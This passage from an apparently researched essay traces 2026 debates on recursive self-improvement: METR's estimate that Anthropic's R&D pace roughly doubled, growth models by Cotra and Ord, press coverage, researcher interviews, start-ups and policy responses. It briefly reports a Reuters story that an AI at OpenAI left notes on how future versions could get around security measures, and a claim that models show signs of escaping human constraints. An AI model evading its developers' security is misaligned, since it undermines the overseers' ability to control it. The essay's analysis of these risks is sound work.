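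Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but argued that a company stopping alone would mainly change which company led. Tom's Hardware commented that a joint pause was "obviously not going to happen".

### METR's measurement

METR published a more independent estimate, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Its staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025, according to a statement quoted in the Associated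 Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

The estimate rests on an index of benchmark scores, Anthropic's own version of one by the research group Epoch. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the figures:

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
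|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look bigger than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

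METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration at the time of the assessment. If that share applies to the extra speed, AI help alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 using the main estimate, but only about 1.3 using the figure of 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

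The result covers tasks that a computer can grade, just as it can score a game of Go, and METR was unsure how well it applied to messier work. METR also reported that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can fully check the conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

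The removed evidence matters because Anthropic had described its pace more cautiously in public than in private. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

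Anthropic also had a higher threshold, for dramatic acceleration. Under the policy in force from July 2026, this threshold is met when progress is twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much, and AI could plausibly be the reason. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company already had. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

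### From one fast year to an explosion

Cotra argued in three steps that a doubled pace implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work.

Overall progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If each supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumed that labour and experiments matter about equally, so that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace then takes nine times the labour, and sustaining it takes still more because the easy improvements are made first. Cotra settled on about ten times the labour, close to the twelvefold gain that some Anthropic staff had informally reported.

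This result depends mostly on the assumption that the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Aschenbrenner's figures from 2024 imply the sixth root instead, so tripling the pace would take 729 times the labour. Nobody thinks AI had multiplied Anthropic's labour that much, so either his assumption was too pessimistic or something else caused much of the acceleration. The staff reports can't settle this, because programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged their own gains.

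The result was also earlier than a well-known forecast. In *AI 2027*, overall progress reaches about twice its normal pace in January 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, put METR's finding several months ahead of that timeline and noted that METR had seen no clear bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" is the usual abbreviation for recursive self-improvement.)

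But one fast year could be a one-off gain. A multiplier that keeps rising after 2026 would be the evidence for Yudkowsky's loop. METR's figure compares only two periods, so it can't show whether the pace will keep increasing.

The philosopher Toby Ord added another condition. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, began with an equation that many recent models use, in which *A* is the ability of the AI and *k* and *r* are constants:

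d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ʳ

If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is greater than 1, *A* becomes infinite on a particular date. The equation leaves out the time it takes to go once around the loop, which Ord calls the generation time. If each model needs at least a month to produce its successor, two years contain at most 24 generations, and 24 finite gains can't add up to infinity. *A* can become infinite by a particular date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

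Ord also found a kind of growth between the two. If the rate is *A* log *A*, growth outpaces any exponential but never becomes infinite. This could still be far too fast for people to manage, so his result is more a correction to the models than a reassurance. He suggested that companies or governments might limit how much AI capability could increase in a month, or require pauses at certain levels. Altman's 2015 proposal that a person approve each round of self-improvement would also have lengthened the generation time.

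### Google, OpenAI and the singularity

Other companies used the old vocabulary more freely than Anthropic did. On 5 August, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would give up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, with a focus on AGI. Hassabis had spoken at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, and before the announcement he had said that people were "standing in the foothills of the singularity". Another Google executive, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, wrote in the week of the announcement that democracies, economies and legal systems were not built for how fast AI was advancing.

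Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* calls the upheaval at Google the clearest institutional evidence yet that the builders of AI see something extraordinary coming. In *Fortune*, Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) describes a more ordinary background of model delays and departures. Both accounts may be right, but companies reorganise for many reasons, so the change is weak evidence about self-improvement.

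Altman said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Musk agreed that month. Vinge had reserved the word for the arrival of beings more intelligent than people, but Axios redefined it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Vinge and Good had treated that acceleration as the cause of what follows.

In September, OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" that could do tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and it aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. It added that people should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement, and that the decision should depend on human control and "informed democratic choices". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 12 September and urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". METR estimated that Anthropic was then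 moving about twice as fast as before.

### How the press explained it

In 2014, reporters mostly quoted famous people who did not work on AI, and few of the best-known statements explained how AI could improve itself. By 2026, they were quoting people who built AI systems, and the coverage usually explained at least part of the process.

The June Axios article *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems create more sophisticated successors. Its only interview is with Jack Clark, who helped write Anthropic's report. He said the company wanted to "socialize the concept" and to reach lawmakers before they began hearing about it in earnest. Anthropic, which had a product to sell, was now bringing officials an idea they had once heard from Bostrom and the existential risk institutes.

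Der Spiegel gave the fullest account. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* (Schlak, 2026) opens with a Reuters report that an AI at OpenAI had left notes on how future versions could get around the company's security measures. The article explains how an AI could program a more powerful copy of itself, which would then program an even more powerful one. It takes the word "foom" from the 2008 debate.

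Schlak also quoted three AI researchers who disagreed. Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, expected the real leap once robots could build more robots. Clune, who worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine, put the chance of self-improving AI at 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five. Zitong Yang, who had just written a doctoral thesis on the subject, doubted it would ever work without people. He pointed out that people still decide which part of the code to improve, and that a system that cannot tell whether its results are good may stop after the first loop. But Clune had co-founded a company to build such systems, and Yang was about to join OpenAI.

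The Associated Press quoted two outsiders in its September explainer, ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that for years people had used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, said that handing the whole process to AI was probably "the worst idea in the history of humanity". *Fortune* ran the same text as Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), put that phrase in its headline, and described Aguirre there as a physics professor. He is a physics professor, but he also runs the group behind the 2015 and 2023 open letters.

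The explainer did readers a service by reporting that companies define self-improvement differently. The differences are large enough to decide whether it has already happened:

| Who and when | What counts as recursive self-improvement | Already happening in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | An AI designs and develops its own successor, fully autonomously | No |
| Axios, August | AI repeatedly helps build stronger successors with minimal human guidance | No |
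| Ord, August | AI does any share of the work, even if people do almost all of it | Yes |
| Amodei, September | "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI" | Yes |
| The older meaning | Each improvement makes the next one easier to find | Unknown |

Anthropic said in June that recursive self-improvement did not yet exist. Three months later, its chief executive wrote that it was the main force behind advances in AI. Both statements can be true without any change in the technology if they use the term in different senses. A reader who saw only the second could easily think that recursive self-improvement in the first sense had been achieved.

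### Twenty-five researchers

Surveys had already found AI researchers divided about an intelligence explosion. To find out why, Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025 (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were at universities.

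Twenty of the 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds, most often because of limits on computing power, though only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. The most common worry, raised in 18 interviews, was that automated research would bring every other danger from AI sooner.

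Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of small steps to automated research, while people at universities more often saw obstacles that would require new ideas. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, but one doctoral student said anyone raising it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers had seen more of the progress first-hand, but they were also more likely to have joined because they believed in it, and their employers needed investors to believe in it.

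The group disagreed about "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One participant said that the more concrete a limit is, the less it has to do with the explosion people fear. Almost all preferred transparency rules, such as a duty to report how much research AI was doing. But half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep their best research models in-house, where outsiders would have trouble seeing them.

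The sample can't represent AI researchers in general. Only 14 per cent of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations, and seven had published on the subject. The interviews also took place before the 2026 measurements.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer noticed the same change of mood at meetings. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, recalled that when he sat down next to a woman at the 2017 Asilomar conference, her first words were "So when do you think the intelligence explosion will happen?" Academics there disliked such speculation. In October 2026 he attended a meeting of safety researchers whose main subject was recursive self-improvement, and joined a group that had to list the conditions for going ahead with it. The very long list ranged from better computer security to ensuring that an AI would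 not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the members had completely different outcomes in mind.

### Start-ups and a stock market listing

Investors put money into self-improving AI before there was an agreed definition of it. Recursive Superintelligence, which Clune founded with Richard Socher and others, raised more than $650 million within a few months, according to Schlak. That is almost twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety in total by 2023. The founders want an AI that sets its own research questions, answers them and learns from each round, but they say little about how they would achieve this.

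Several other start-ups had similar aims. Conitzer lists Ricursive (sic) Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Jeff Dean, Google's former chief scientist, left the company in August to launch Discovery Loop with several colleagues. They planned to use their automated research system first to improve its own designs. Google backed the start-up with money and computing power, and two venture capital firms led its funding. OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of another start-up, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement.

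The link between the idea of self-improving AI and investment is much clearer here than in 2010, when Thiel backed DeepMind for a mix of reasons that nobody can now separate. These companies offered investors self-improving AI as the product. Investors could back them without thinking success was likely. At Clune's odds of one in two within five years, a large enough reward would justify the investment, despite an even chance that the product won't exist by then.

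Far more money was at stake in Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public. Salvaggio (2026) reported in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion and that the offering was set for 18 November, thirteen days after METR's assessment. The Associated Press thought it could be the largest public offering ever. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the June figures on Claude's code, which nobody had audited, came out days after Anthropic filed to go public.

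### Marketing, and the meaning of "self"

This timing is the best evidence for the charge that the term has become marketing. A company about to sell shares gains if buyers believe its product will soon improve itself. Loose definitions also help such a company, because "recursive self-improvement" can refer to a coding assistant in one sentence and suggest an intelligence explosion in the next. Some researchers in the interview study also said that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate.

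Conitzer doubted that a company would advertise by explaining how much damage its product could do. That is only a partial answer, because warning that a technology is very powerful can also attract investors. METR's work is a better answer, because its staff saw the private data and concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. A company concerned only with promotion would hardly have chosen the lower number. Anthropic did have another reason to prefer it, since a figure of two would have been close to one of its own safety thresholds.

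The acceleration therefore seems real, at least on tasks with clear answers, and the company seems interested in publicising it. Salvaggio raised the separate question of whether the acceleration amounts to *self*-improvement by asking what the "self" is.

Salvaggio starts from how the models learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model produces answers, a program checks them, and further training makes the successful patterns more common. This works well for code and mathematics because a program can check the answers. In research, somebody also has to decide what is worth checking. Salvaggio cites a technical paper's point that any such loop relies on an automatic signal to stand in for a person's judgement. He thinks current models can't supply that signal for every part of their own development.

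His strongest evidence is a study in which AI agents tackled the research questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but, according to Salvaggio, failed badly at the rest. They kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed and made poor use of feedback. This agrees with Yang's point about checking results and with what Anthropic said was missing.

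Salvaggio also compared a closed system of AI agents with a microphone placed too near its speaker, where the same sound loops until it becomes noise. The comparison fits a group of identical, unsupervised agents, but not Anthropic in 2026, where people chose the directions, rejected bad results and supplied more computers. In that case the "self" that improves is the whole company, as it was in Engelbart's laboratory in the 1960s. METR's estimate is the first good evidence against Hanson's view that such tools don't make a team radically more productive, but it doesn't settle whether the tools could work without the team.

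### Campaigners, courts and governments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, as Vinge's argument from competition predicts. Several people who worried about self-improving AI concluded that companies like Anthropic could not be trusted with it. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a viral post that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

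On 18 November the Center for AI Safety released a statement that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the complaint that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The centre counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Its one-sentence statement of 2023 had named no company or mechanism, so signing the new one meant agreeing to much more.

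Six days earlier, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), they want a court to block further work on the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite as evidence public warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. The lawsuit does not bind the companies unless the court issues an order.

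The White House chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. On the three-step scale, the accord belongs at the middle step, study or monitoring. It has deadlines, which the requests of 2016 to 2021 lacked, but the companies accepted them voluntarily. Auditors could do what METR did at Anthropic if the standards give them similar access and let them publish more.

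The accord is less about superintelligence than its title suggests. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI. An executive order signed the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged. The order requires only a change of vocabulary, so it does no more than mention Bostrom's idea. It also makes the idea harder to discuss, because the government's term would cover even Musk's spam filter of 2014 before it had improved itself.

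Some commentators wanted Congress to do more. Mowshowitz supported a proposal to subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the evidence the company had removed from METR's assessment. They could then judge for themselves how strong that evidence was.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay warning that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay also counts as a mention on the three-step scale because it gives no company or agency a duty. A year earlier, participants in the interview study who knew Chinese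 AI research had described widespread scepticism in China about an intelligence explosion.
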